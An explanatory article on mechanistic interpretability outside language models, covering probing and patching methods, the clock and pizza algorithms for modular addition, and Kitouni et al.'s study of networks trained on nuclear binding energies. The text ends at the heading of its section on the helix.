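# Mechanisms learned by neural networks beyond language models: Kitouni et al. 2024 and related studies

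## What does it mean to find a mechanism inside a neural network?

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a neural network's outputs by the computations its internal parts carry out. Engineers choose a network's general form and training procedure, but nobody writes the computation it ends up performing. Training adjusts thousands, millions or billions of numbers until the outputs fit the data, so anyone who wants to know how the finished network works has to examine its internals.

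Most such work has concerned language models, but a smaller literature studies networks trained on nuclear data, arithmetic, games, photographs, proteins, cells and planetary motion. Kitouni et al. (2024), for example, found a helix and terms of known nuclear theory inside networks trained on the properties of atomic nuclei. How much such a result explains, and whether it is informative about other networks, depends on what kind of claim the evidence supports.

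### A network small enough to read

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another by passing it through layers of units. Each unit multiplies the incoming numbers by its weights, adds up the results and a constant called its bias, and applies a simple non-linear function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The weights and biases do not change after training. The activations, which are the values the units take as the network processes an input, depend on that input.

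Consider a network built by hand to take two whole numbers from 1 to 20, *a* and *b*, and to output 1 if their sum is even and 0 if it is odd. It starts with a lookup table that gives each number *n* an embedding, the vector by which the network represents that item. Here the embedding has two entries, (*n*, *p*), where *p* is +1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones, so 6 becomes (6, +1) and 7 becomes (7, −1). Two hidden units then work on the parities:

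h₁ = ReLU(p_a + p_b − 1)

h₂ = ReLU(−p_a − p_b − 1)

output = h₁ + h₂

If both numbers are even, h₁ is 1 and h₂ is 0. If both are odd, h₁ is 0 and h₂ is 1. If one is even and the other is odd, both units are 0. The output is correct for all 400 pairs.

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, and this network represents two, size and parity. Each has its own entry in the embedding only because the example was made by hand. If we rotate every embedding by 30 degrees and adjust the hidden units' weights to match, the outputs stay the same, but neither entry represents size or parity alone. Parity is now represented by a direction in the activations, which is a weighted combination of entries. Features in trained networks are often spread across entries in this way, which is why Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) defined features as directions in *Zoom In*, an essay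 on image-recognition networks that supplied much of the field's vocabulary. Single units can be hard to interpret. For example, the essay describes one that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Such units are called polysemantic.

A circuit is a set of features or components, together with the connections between them, that carries out one identifiable computation. In the parity network, the circuit runs from the two parity entries through h₁ and h₂ to the output. Size is not part of the circuit because no weight connects it to anything.

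The example therefore shows how principal component analysis, a very common first step, can mislead. The principal components (PCs) of a set of vectors are the directions along which the vectors vary most, ranked by variance. Across the twenty embeddings, the variance of size is 33.25 and that of parity is 1, so the first PC lies almost exactly along size and accounts for 97% of the total. Plotting it would show a number line that the network never uses and miss the parity information it does use, which is in the remaining 3%. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, make the general point that variance need not track the information of interest. They add that PCs must be at right angles to one another, whereas a network's features may overlap.

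Real networks also differ in how their parts are connected. A convolutional network slides the same small grid of weights across an image. A recurrent network feeds its activations back into itself at the next time step. A transformer keeps a running vector for each position in a sequence and adds to it layer by layer. Attention heads bring in information from other positions, and small blocks of ordinary layers, called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), process each position separately.

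### What the methods can and cannot show

The easiest test is a probe, a simple model trained to read a quantity out of a network's activations. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, liken linear probes to thermometers inserted into the hidden layers. A linear probe on the parity network's embeddings would recover size perfectly, although size has no effect on any output. So a successful probe shows that the network represents a quantity, but not that the network uses it. A very flexible probe may not show even that the quantity is represented, because the probe can compute it itself. Given *n*, for example, it could learn to predict whether *n* is prime, which the network doesn't represent anywhere. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend using simple probes and comparing them with probes trained on random representations.

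Ablation goes further by removing or zeroing a component to see what the network can no longer do. Without h₁, the parity network fails on the 100 pairs of even numbers but still gets the other 300 right, which is good evidence about what h₁ does. Zeroing the size entries changes nothing. In a large network, a null result like this is weaker evidence that a component is unused, since a second pathway may carry the same information. A parity entry is never zero on a real input, so zeroing it also puts the network in a state it otherwise never enters. Researchers often substitute the component's average value instead, but here the average parity is also zero because there are ten even numbers and ten odd ones.

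Activation patching avoids that problem by copying activations from a run on one input into a run on another to see which ones change the output. The network outputs 0 for (3, 6) and 1 for (4, 6). Copying only the parity entry for 4 into the run on (3, 6) changes the output to 1, while copying only the size entry leaves it at 0.

Patching can still mislead when the researcher has picked the wrong direction to patch. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) illustrates an argument by Makelov and colleagues with three activations. The first varies with the property under study, but nothing downstream reads it, as with size above. The second feeds the output but is zero on every normal input. The third is the one the network normally uses to produce the output. Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2, a direction midway between the first two, adds half of the difference in the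 unread activation to the dormant one. This changes the output, so the experiment succeeds even though the network's normal route played no part in it. *Position* (2026), a paper on the unstated premises of causal claims in this field, lists among the assumptions behind patching that no such dormant parallel circuits exist and that the chosen components account for every causal pathway.

Steering means adding a chosen direction to the activations, or rescaling weights, to change behaviour in a predicted way. Adding 2 to the parity entry for 3 makes the network treat 3 as even. But adding 2 to the entry for 4, when 4 is paired with 6, gives an output of 3, which is not a valid answer. Barez and colleagues report a similar weakness in trained networks, where directions that work on one set of inputs often fail on another, and a successful intervention may act through several features at once.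 Successful steering is therefore evidence only that the change influences the network's behaviour.

Large networks pose a further problem, because they appear to represent more features than they have units, packing them along directions that overlap slightly. This idea, called superposition, remains a hypothesis, but it motivates one of the field's most popular tools. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. It approximates an activation vector *h* as *Dz*, where the columns of *D* are the dictionary's directions and *z* is a list of coefficients, nearly all of them zero. In the standard version, training minimises

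‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

so that the first term rewards accuracy and the second, weighted by λ, rewards using few features. The advantage over probes is that nobody has to name the features beforehand. The drawback is instability. Retrain an SAE on the same data from a different random start, and according to Barez and colleagues fewer than half of its features often come back, although frequent and clear-cut ones tend to be stable. One striking feature from one SAE is thus rather thin evidence about the network underneath.

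SAEs describe the activations at one point in a network but not how a layer produced them. A transcoder is a sparse network trained to reproduce a layer's input-output behaviour, which lets researchers trace connections between features across the layer. However, these connections are in the transcoder, and the original layer can compute the same outputs differently. The outputs also don't always match closely. In an 18-layer language model that Barez and colleagues discuss, replacing every MLP with a transcoder left the model's top prediction unchanged on only about 50% of test prompts.

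### Four grades of claim

"We found the mechanism" can therefore mean several things, and it helps to give them names.

| Grade | What the researcher claims | Typical evidence | In the parity network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Readout | The quantity can be read out of the activations | Probe | True of size and of parity |
| Effect | Changing the quantity changes the output | Ablation, patching, steering | True of parity only |
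| Steps | The operations that compute the quantity, or the output from it, are known | Weights or connections traced from feature to feature | The formulas for h₁ and h₂ |
| Prediction | The account forecasts behaviour in new conditions | Edited weights, unfamiliar inputs | See below |

Prediction is the most demanding grade. If the bias of h₁ is changed from −1 to +1, the formulas imply, without running the network, that mixed pairs will now give 1 instead of 0. They also imply that the network cannot handle 21, since the lookup table has no row for it. Someone who knew only that the network "checks whether the sum is even" would get both cases wrong. Olah and colleagues proposed the weight-editing test as a way to make claims about circuits falsifiable. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network as using knowledge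 of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal with it. A curve fitted to past outputs may also forecast well, but it doesn't count as a mechanism because its forecast doesn't follow from an account of the network's steps.

Published claims tend to be stronger than their evidence. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) sorts methods onto three rungs: observation, intervention, and counterfactual claims about what would have happened in a particular case. It then compares the rung of the evidence with the rung of the wording. Concluding that "the model encodes X" from a successful linear probe goes two rungs beyond the evidence, while concluding that "this is the circuit" from a successful patch goes one rung beyond it.

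Even careful work at the Steps grade usually gives only a partial explanation. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in the behaviour it is supposed to produce, and it is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once.

### What it means for a finding to generalise

A separate matter is how far a result reaches beyond the network it came from, and "generalise" has at least three senses here.

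It may mean that the same *method* works on other networks. Researchers have adapted steering and some circuit-analysis tools from transformers to newer recurrent designs such as Mamba and RWKV, with varying success. But a method can work on every network and still reveal something different in each.

Finding a mechanism may mean finding one that recurs in other training runs or architectures. Every run starts from random weights, set by a number called the seed, so the least demanding test is to train again with a new seed and look for the same mechanism.

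Or it may mean that similar mechanisms appear on different *tasks*, for example if networks trained on unrelated problems repeatedly learned the same few methods.

Researchers have not agreed on what counts as the same mechanism recurring in another network. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, suggests five ways in which components of two models might correspond. They might do the same job, develop at similar points in training, sit at similar depths, interact with other components in similar ways, or occupy similar regions of the space of weights. Components can correspond in one of these ways but not another. The rotated parity network, for example, does exactly the same job as the original with different weights. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), which compares training runs of small language models, proposes that features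 recur across seeds in a looser sense, matching once one set of activations has been suitably rotated. Barez and colleagues similarly distinguish weak universality, where networks converge on the same algorithm, from strong universality, where their internal representations converge as well.

The universality hypothesis holds that networks trained separately on similar tasks learn similar features and circuits. Earlier work on "convergent learning" had already found correlated neurons in separately trained networks when *Zoom In*, the March 2020 essay that made the idea prominent, presented it as the last of three openly speculative claims: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." The essay's evidence, which it called anecdotal, was a handful of low-level visual features, including curve detectors, found in several image-recognition architectures. It also explained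 that correlated neurons don't prove that two networks share a feature, because a detector of fur texture and a detector of dog bodies would fire on many of the same pictures and still be different features.

Their wording covers both recurrence across models and similarity across tasks, but the evidence for recurrence across models was stronger. The features appeared in several architectures, but the task changed only in moving from one collection of photographs, ImageNet, to another, Places365.

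Later work has added evidence but has not settled the question. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) collects reports of similar representations across random starts, widths, architectures, datasets and training objectives. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) compares such findings with others in which nearly identical training produced markedly different models, and observes that the studies disagree partly because they define "equivalent" differently. Most of the results showing similarity compare whole representations, so networks with quite different circuits could produce them. Barez and colleagues consider weak universality supported and strong universality less so, because recent studies have found that the similarity measures behind the strong form are fragile.

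Researchers disagree about how much depends on the hypothesis that different networks learn similar mechanisms. Sawant and Krejčí consider the effort to understand large language models practically doomed if the hypothesis is false, because every network might then solve the same task in its own way. Olah and colleagues thought that its being false would not be completely fatal, but that researchers would have to concentrate on a few especially important models. The milder view seems right. A mechanism established in one network remains a fact about that network even if others work differently, though researchers would have to start afresh with each network.

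### Beyond language models

Here, "beyond language models" means networks that learn from something other than human-written text, whatever their architecture. They include convolutional networks that classify photographs, recurrent networks that play puzzle games, and transformers trained on amino acid sequences or gene activity. Some of these transformers closely resemble the networks behind chatbots, and biologists often call the ones trained on amino acids protein language models, but no human wrote the sequences they train on. Interpretability researchers developed most of their current tools on text-generating transformers, so other kinds of network are a fair test of whether those tools work more widely.

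Networks trained on subjects other than language are useful to study mainly because many of those subjects have known right answers. Nuclear physicists have the semi-empirical mass formula, which uses five terms to estimate the binding energy of a nucleus, based on treating it as a liquid drop. Chess has exact rules, laboratories have measured the shapes of many proteins, and Newton's laws give the force on a planet. A researcher who thinks a network has learned one of these answers can compare the network's version with the known one, term by term. This is seldom possible for a language model's representation of a concept such as irony.

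Knowing the right answer to a task does not tell researchers how a network computes it. Barez and colleagues call for benchmark tasks whose circuits are known in advance, but natural problems do not come with known circuits. A network can predict binding energies well without computing any of the formula's five terms. In some domains, networks also outperform existing theory. Sharkey and colleagues point to protein folding, where networks predict structures that no human can work out from the sequence. They argue that a system that outperforms human-designed tools probably represents something about the world that people do not yet know. In such domains, researchers can use known answers to check only part of what they find, and the part they cannot check may be the most interesting.

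## Do networks trained on the same arithmetic learn the same algorithm?

Modular addition wraps around at a fixed number, called the modulus. Five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, so 9 + 5 = 2 mod 12. The task suits interpretability research because the right answer is known for every input and there are few enough inputs to test a network on all of them. With a modulus of 113, there are only 12,769 pairs of numbers to add.

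Networks also learn the task in an odd pattern called grokking. They memorise the training examples early, keep failing on all the unseen pairs for thousands of passes through the data, and then fairly suddenly get those right. Researchers wanted to know what had changed inside the networks. Kitouni and colleagues later used the same arithmetic as a simple model for their nuclear networks, and *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes the set-up as still widely used to study grokking.

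### The clock

In 2022 Ziming Liu, Ouail Kitouni and colleagues reported that networks trained on modular addition arrange their embeddings in circles. Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out how a small transformer uses these circles in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). Each number *a* gets an angle of 360° × *ka*/*n*, where *n* is the modulus and *k* is a whole number called the frequency. With *n* = 12 and *k* = 1 this is a clock face with 30° per hour, so 5 sits at 150° and 9 at 270°. These angles add up to 420°, which is the same direction as 60°, the position of 2.

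The network stores coordinates, not angles. It represents 5 as (cos 150°, sin 150°) = (−0.87, 0.5) and 9 as (0, −1), and it adds the angles with two school identities:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B = (−0.87)(0) − (0.5)(−1) = 0.5

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B = (0.5)(0) + (−0.87)(−1) = 0.87

The point (0.5, 0.87) lies at 60°. The last layer gives each candidate answer *c* a score of cos(60° − 30°*c*). The score is 1 for the right answer, 2, 0.87 for its neighbours 1 and 3, and −1 for 8.

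The right answer's score of 1 is only slightly above its neighbours' 0.87, and the gap shrinks as the modulus grows. With a modulus of 113, the neighbours would score 0.998. The network widens the gap by running several clocks at different frequencies and adding their scores. Nanda and colleagues' main network used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and each neighbour scores about −2.

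The evidence for this account is unusually good. The five-frequency formula explained 95% of the variance in the network's scores across all combinations of two inputs and a candidate answer. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made performance much worse, while removing all the others slightly improved it. Nanda and colleagues also replaced 433 of the 512 units in the MLP with the formulas they had fitted to them, and accuracy did not change. This is a claim at the Steps grade described in the previous section. The analysis also helped explain grokking. The circuit took shape between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, while accuracy on unseen pairs was still flat. The sudden improvement came afterwards, as the network shed what it had memorised.

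### The pizza

The two identities require the network to multiply one number's coordinates by the other's. Ordinary layers only add up weighted inputs, but attention can multiply because the weight an attention head puts on a number depends on the numbers themselves. To see what happens without this multiplication, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained transformers with a modulus of 59 and fixed the attention in some of them so that it only added the two embeddings. Those networks still learned the task perfectly and still had circles, but they used the circles differently.

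For 5 + 9, the midpoint between (−0.87, 0.5) and (0, −1) is (−0.43, −0.25), which lies inside the circle at an angle of 210°. Doubling that angle gives 420°, which is the same as 60°, so the answer is again 2. This works because the midpoint of two points on a circle always lies in the direction of their average angle or exactly opposite it. Doubling the average gives the sum and removes the ambiguity, since 30° and 210° both double to 60°. Each answer corresponds to a pair of opposite slices of the disc, hence the name "pizza".

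Doubling an angle needs no multiplication of the inputs, only absolute values, which two ReLU units can supply: |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The trick is that |cos t| − |sin t| is always close to cos 2t. For the midpoint (x, y) = (−0.43, −0.25),

|x| − |y| ≈ 0.18

(|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2 ≈ 0.35

and the point (0.18, 0.35) lies at 63°, near enough to 60° for 2 to win. Trained networks use a finer approximation with more terms. In one that Zhong and colleagues took apart weight by weight, 44 units served a single circle.

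The method has a weakness, which shows in the formulas for the two scores, where *w* stands for 360°*k*/*n*:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. For 5 and 9 it is 0.5, so the pizza algorithm reaches the right answer with half the confidence. For 1 and 7, which sit opposite each other, it is zero, because their midpoint is the centre of the circle. The midpoint of 2 and 8 is also the centre, which has no direction, so no later layer can distinguish 1 + 7 = 8 from 2 + 8 = 10.

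Using several frequencies solves the problem of pairs that cancel or nearly cancel, provided the modulus is odd. With a modulus of 12, odd frequencies leave 1 and 7 exactly opposite each other, and even frequencies put their sum, 8, on the same spot as 2, so adding frequencies does not help. With an odd modulus, no two numbers are ever exactly opposite, and pairs that nearly cancel at one frequency usually do not at another. The main circles in Zhong and colleagues' pizza network had frequencies 3, 17 and 44. The midpoint of two numbers that differ by 10 is only 0.03 of the radius from the centre at frequency 3, but 0.93 of the radius at frequency 17. When the researchers reduced the embeddings to a single circle, accuracy fell to 32.8% overall and to zero for particular differences between *a* and *b*, as the formula implies. Accuracy was 91.4% with three circles and 100% with six.

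The transformer with ordinary attention, by contrast, needed only three circles for perfect accuracy, and with fewer circles its mistakes did not depend on the difference between the inputs. For the fixed-attention network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores of individual circles, and the clock formula explained about 75%. Zhong and colleagues then varied the strength of attention continuously. Most networks with circular embeddings used the clock algorithm above a certain strength and the pizza algorithm below it, and wider networks needed stronger attention to use the clock. Some networks seemed to be hybrids. So networks with the same training data and the same perfect accuracy learned different algorithms depending on how they were designed.

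Results in an appendix to the same paper complicate both accounts. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task had circular embeddings by the researchers' test, and the share was between 6% and 12% among those with two to four layers. The others had embeddings that looked like lines or three-dimensional loops. The test, which examined the first four principal components, may partly explain the low shares. The loops resembled Lissajous curves, which come from plotting waves of different frequencies against one another, so some of these networks may have had ordinary circles that the components mixed together.

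### From addition to shuffling

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) examines whether one algorithm covers a whole family of tasks, each based on a group. A group is a set of operations that can be combined and undone, such as modular addition. Another example is S5, the 120 ways of shuffling five objects. Given two shuffles, the network has to output the single shuffle that equals one followed by the other. The order matters, unlike in modular addition.

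They thought it did. Mathematicians can assign a matrix to every element of a group so that multiplying two matrices matches combining the two elements. Such an assignment is called a representation, and one that cannot be split into smaller parts is called irreducible. In the proposed algorithm, the network looks up the matrices for *a* and *b*, multiplies them, and multiplies the result by the inverse of each candidate answer's matrix. It then adds up the diagonal of each product. The sum is largest for the correct answer, because the product is then the identity matrix. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations, each frequency is one irreducible representation, and the algorithm becomes the clock algorithm.

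Chughtai and colleagues found signs of this in MLPs and transformers trained on seven groups, with four seeds each. In their main S5 network, two representations accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the scores. Removing the larger one's product matrix from the hidden units raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, worse than guessing, although that product made up only 11% of the relevant units' variance. Most of the rest came from the two input matrices passing through. The account of how a layer of ReLUs multiplied one four-by-four matrix by another remained partly conjecture.

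The choice of representations, their number and the order in which they appeared all varied from seed to seed. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that weak universality held for these tasks but strong universality did not.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment for S5 and S6 with the same architecture and reached a different conclusion. They found that almost every hidden unit received only a handful of distinct values. In one kind of unit in the S5 network, the first shuffle's contribution depends only on which of the five places it moves a certain object to. The second shuffle's contribution depends only on which place it moves to a certain target. The contributions cancel exactly when the two places match, which is when the combined shuffle takes that object to that target. Otherwise the unit, or a partner with the signs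 reversed, fires and rules out that move. Together, 25 of these checks (five objects by five places) identify the combined shuffle. The sets of shuffles that make the same contribution to such a unit are called cosets.

This account involves no matrix multiplication. Two careful teams had interpreted the same network very differently, so Stander and colleagues warned that it is very hard to be confident of one's conclusions, even about a network this small.

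Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, argued that each team had seen part of the structure. In the S5 networks, the four-by-four matrices permute five evenly spaced vectors. A unit built from these vectors belongs to a single representation, as Chughtai and colleagues had found, and also takes only a few values, as Stander and colleagues had found.

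They tested this account more strictly than ablation does, by turning it into a program that reads a network's weights and proves a minimum accuracy without trying every input. For 45% of their S5 networks, the program guaranteed at least 95% accuracy, and it ran about three times faster than brute force. The earlier explanations alone yielded no useful guarantee. Judged by this kind of proof, even the better account leaves something out for most of the networks.

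### One template for all of them?

By 2025, researchers had described the algorithms these networks learn in terms of clocks, pizzas, matrices and cosets. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) proposed that all of them carry out one general strategy, called the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem.

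The exact Chinese Remainder Theorem splits a problem into smaller ones. Since 12 = 3 × 4, and 3 and 4 share no factor, a number from 0 to 11 is fixed by its remainders on division by 3 and by 4. To add 5 and 9 modulo 12, we add the remainders separately. On division by 3 they are 2 and 0, which add to 2, so the answer is 2, 5, 8 or 11. On division by 4 they are 1 and 1, which also add to 2, so the answer is 2, 6 or 10. Only 2 is in both lists. Each list is a coset. The members of the first all land on the same point of the circle for a unit of frequency 4, so that unit does not distinguish them. The same is true of the second list and a unit of frequency 3.

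A prime modulus such as 59 has no factors to split into. The proposal is that networks still do something similar, using sets whose members are close together on a circle instead of identical. At frequency 17, for instance, adding 7 to a number moves it one place round the circle, since 7 × 17 = 119, which is 1 more than twice 59. So 0, 7, 14 and 21 are neighbours, and a run of neighbours like this is an approximate coset. One circle narrows the answer to one such run, another circle with a different ordering narrows it to another run, and the right answer is where the runs overlap.

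The mathematics rests on an assumption about individual units, which McCracken and colleagues call the simple neuron model. Before the ReLU, each unit computes

cos(w(a − s)) + cos(w(b − t))

with a single frequency and two offsets, *s* and *t*. Its effect on the score of answer *c* is a multiple of cos(w(c − s − t)). The unit doesn't multiply anything. Given this model, and frequencies picked at random, they prove that the number of frequencies needed for a comfortable lead grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For a modulus of 59, their bound says that five frequencies are enough to put the right answer ahead of every rival by a tenth of its own score, with 90% probability. For a modulus of 5,900, nine are enough.

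They tested this on MLPs and transformers with one to four layers, using fixed or learnable attention and moduli including primes, highly composite numbers and powers of two. The number of frequencies did grow roughly with the logarithm. The simple formula fitted nearly every unit in the first layer, and they could replace units with fitted waves without losing accuracy over wide ranges of training settings. With a modulus of 66, where exact cosets exist, networks tended to learn the frequencies that produce them.

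The simple formula does not cover the waves in a + b that also appear in later layers of transformers. Another exception is an MLP with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding, which learns all the available frequencies, whose number is about half the modulus. It learns only a handful if it has a trainable embedding or a second layer. McCracken and colleagues say they do not know why.

There is strong evidence that these networks use a few single-frequency waves, but weaker evidence for the Chinese Remainder Theorem interpretation. Any wave is high on some stretch of its own circle and low on the rest, so a unit that follows the formula will almost inevitably fire on an approximate coset. The preference for exact cosets at 66 does support the interpretation, since the definition does not require it. The evidence for extending the interpretation to shuffles is weaker still. The team did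 not train networks on S5 but relied on Stander and colleagues' account, which Wu and colleagues had already found incomplete, and they offered the claim about groups in general as a conjecture.

### Comparing whole representations

In December 2025, largely the same team returned to the clock and the pizza in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025). This time they analysed all the units that share a frequency as a group, rather than one unit at a time. They prove that if each unit has the same offset for both inputs, the group carries only two numbers, cos wa + cos wb and sin wa + sin wb. These are twice the coordinates of the pizza's midpoint, and over all pairs of inputs they fill a disc. If the offsets are independent, the group carries four numbers, the two coordinates of each input, and the pairs form a torus, the surface of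 a doughnut. Under these assumptions, the clock's single circle cannot appear at this stage.

The researchers then downloaded one of the networks that Zhong and colleagues had published as an example of the clock algorithm. Before the ReLU, two principal components explained over 99% of the variance in one of its frequency groups, and the points formed a disc, as in the pizza algorithm. Across hundreds of further networks, those with learnable attention and those with fixed attention had nearly the same distribution of offsets. The exception was an MLP that receives the two embeddings side by side instead of added together, which learned the torus. In deeper networks, both the disc and the torus became a circle by the output. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues concluded that the clock circuit "does not occur naturally in practice."

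Their own results suggest that claim is too strong. They recomputed a measure that Zhong and colleagues had used to distinguish clocks from pizzas, which compares how the output responds to small changes in each of the two embeddings. The two kinds of transformer still differed substantially on this measure, with a statistical distance of 0.77, compared with a maximum of 1.35 between any two designs. They also report that some units in the networks with learnable attention contain a product term of the kind the clock needs, and describe attention as a weak extra source of non-linearity.

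Most of what Nanda and colleagues showed still holds if the representation is a disc. Much of their evidence concerned the units after the ReLU and the final scores, where the sines and cosines of a + b are present on either account. But the multiplication now seems to happen mostly in the ReLU, and *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that the ReLU can be enough. For an odd prime modulus, a network with no attention whose units follow the simple formula with random offsets gets any given sum right with a probability that approaches 1 as the network gets wider.

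### What the agreement is worth

Some of the apparent variety between networks has turned out to come from how researchers describe them. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows this for networks trained on modular multiplication. Earlier researchers had looked for a few clean frequencies in these networks but found every frequency present. However, multiplication turns into addition if you relabel each number by its logarithm. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. With the numbers relabelled this way, the multiplication network shows the familiar clock structure.

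*Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) also reports the waves in a network trained with a procedure quite unlike the usual one. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves that a wide enough network could also reach perfect accuracy with weights shaped like square waves. The task therefore does not require the waves that keep appearing, and their recurrence shows which solutions training tends to produce.

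The weak form of universality seems to hold for modular addition, so someone analyzing a new network trained on this task can start with a Fourier transform and expect, in most designs, to find a handful of frequencies. But the shared description omits some details that matter for prediction. A fixed-attention network reduced to one circle fails on particular differences between the inputs, while the transformer with ordinary attention does not. Both networks "intersect approximate cosets", so that description can't predict which one will fail. McCracken and colleagues chose a description that covers more networks by leaving out detail, which makes it too abstract to predict what an edit will do.

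It also leaves open which frequencies or representations a given network will learn. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) extends the theory of why networks learn irreducible representations to all finite groups. *Math for AI safety* (2026) still lists the choice among them, which varies with the random seed, as an open problem. According to that paper, the choice matters because two networks that fit their training data equally well can behave differently on unfamiliar inputs. Modular addition cannot show how often this happens, because the task has only a few thousand possible input pairs.

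## What did Kitouni et al. find in networks trained on nuclear data?

In *From Neurons to Neutrons*, Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict the properties of atomic nuclei, then looked inside them for known physics. A network trained on modular addition can recover an exact rule, but nuclear physicists have no exact rule that they can apply to most nuclei. They have only measurements, a rough formula from 1935 and many later corrections to it. Three of the five researchers had been on the team that reported circular embeddings in modular addition in 2022, and the new study started the same way, by plotting the embeddings along their principal components.

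### The task and the network

The number of protons, Z, and the number of neutrons, N, together identify a nucleus. Protons and neutrons are both called nucleons, and the total number of nucleons is A. Iron-56, the most common form of iron, has Z = 26 and N = 30, so A = 56.

The dataset covers 3,363 nuclei, with Z up to 118 and N up to 178. For each one, the network predicts up to ten quantities. The most important is the binding energy, the energy needed to split the nucleus into separate nucleons. Physicists give it in MeV or keV (1 MeV is 1,000 keV). The other nine are the charge radius, six energies that describe removing particles from the nucleus or letting it decay, and Z and N themselves. Some of the values are estimates data evaluators extrapolated from neighbouring nuclei, and Kitouni and colleagues generally include these when they report errors.

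Predicting Z and N is not trivial, because the network never receives them as numbers. It receives one embedding for "26 protons", one for "30 neutrons" and one for the quantity to predict, and all of these start out random. The initial embeddings therefore contain no information that 27 comes after 26 or that 26 is even.

The main network is a small transformer, two layers deep and 2,048 units wide, which Kitouni and colleagues trained for 200,000 passes through the data. They fixed its attention so that every position gets equal weight, as Zhong and colleagues did in their "pizza" networks. This makes it close to a plain feedforward network. They chose this design partly because it makes the embeddings easier to interpret. They say that ordinary attention gives a qualitatively different solution, so the findings describe this design in particular.

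### The formula physicists already had

In full, the semi-empirical mass formula (SEMF), the liquid-drop formula, is

E = a_V A − a_S A^(2/3) − a_C Z(Z − 1)/A^(1/3) − a_A (N − Z)²/A ± a_P/√A

Physicists choose the five coefficients to fit measured nuclei. In *Coefficients and terms of the liquid drop model and mass formula*, Royer and Gautier used 1,522 nuclei and got 15.7827, 17.9042, 0.72404, 23.7193 and 11 MeV. The calculation for iron-56 below uses these values.

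| Term | What it accounts for | Iron-56 (MeV) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Volume | Each nucleon attracts its near neighbours | +883.8 |
| Surface | Nucleons at the surface have fewer neighbours | −262.1 |
| Coulomb | Protons repel one another | −123.0 |
| Asymmetry | Unequal numbers of protons and neutrons push some of them into higher energy levels | −6.8 |
| Pairing | Nucleons pair up: positive if Z and N are both even, negative if both are odd, otherwise zero | +1.5 |
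| Total | | 493.4 |

The measured value is about 492.3 MeV, so the formula is off by roughly 0.2%.

The five-term formula is less accurate for nuclei whose protons or neutrons exactly fill an energy shell, which happens at the "magic numbers" 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126. Lead-208 has 82 protons and 126 neutrons, both magic. The formula predicts a binding energy of 1,622.6 MeV for it, while the measured value is about 1,636.4 MeV. Royer and Gautier add a separate shell correction, which is 12.8 MeV for lead-208 and only 0.05 MeV for iron-56.

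Kitouni and colleagues use a simpler shell term. Count how far Z and N each are from the nearest magic number, call the two distances ν_Z and ν_N, and compute

P = ν_Z ν_N / (ν_Z + ν_N)

The correction is a multiple of P plus a multiple of P². Iron-56 has 26 protons and 30 neutrons, each two away from 28, so P is 1. Dysprosium-164 has 66 protons and 98 neutrons, each 16 away from 82, so P is 8.

Networks can predict binding energies far better than the SEMF. *NuCLR* (Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper on a similar network, reported a root-mean-square (RMS) error of 130 keV on nuclei withheld from training. It gave errors of about 3,000 keV for the SEMF and about 300 keV for the best physics model, so a network this accurate must have learned more than the liquid-drop model.

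### Mapping the network's predictions

To see how the embeddings affect the output, Kitouni and colleagues use a technique they call latent space topography. For proton numbers, it works like this:

1. Find the principal components of all the proton embeddings. Kitouni and colleagues count from zero, so PC0 is the direction of greatest variance.
2. Pick two components and lay an even grid of points over the plane they define.
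3. Turn each grid point back into a full-length embedding, giving every other component its average value.
4. Feed this invented embedding to the network in place of a real proton number, keep the neutron number fixed, and record the predicted binding energy.
5. Colour the plane by predicted energy and mark where the real proton numbers lie.

Applied to modular addition, the same procedure produces a map divided into pizza slices. In the nuclear network, with N fixed at 100, the map of PC0 and PC1 is mostly a slope. Binding energy rises steadily along PC0, and the proton numbers lie along it in order. We would expect this from the volume term, which grows with every nucleon added.

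The method changes the network's input and observes the output, so it provides evidence at the Effect grade. But most points in the plane are not the embedding of any proton number, and the map does not show what the other components do.

### The helix

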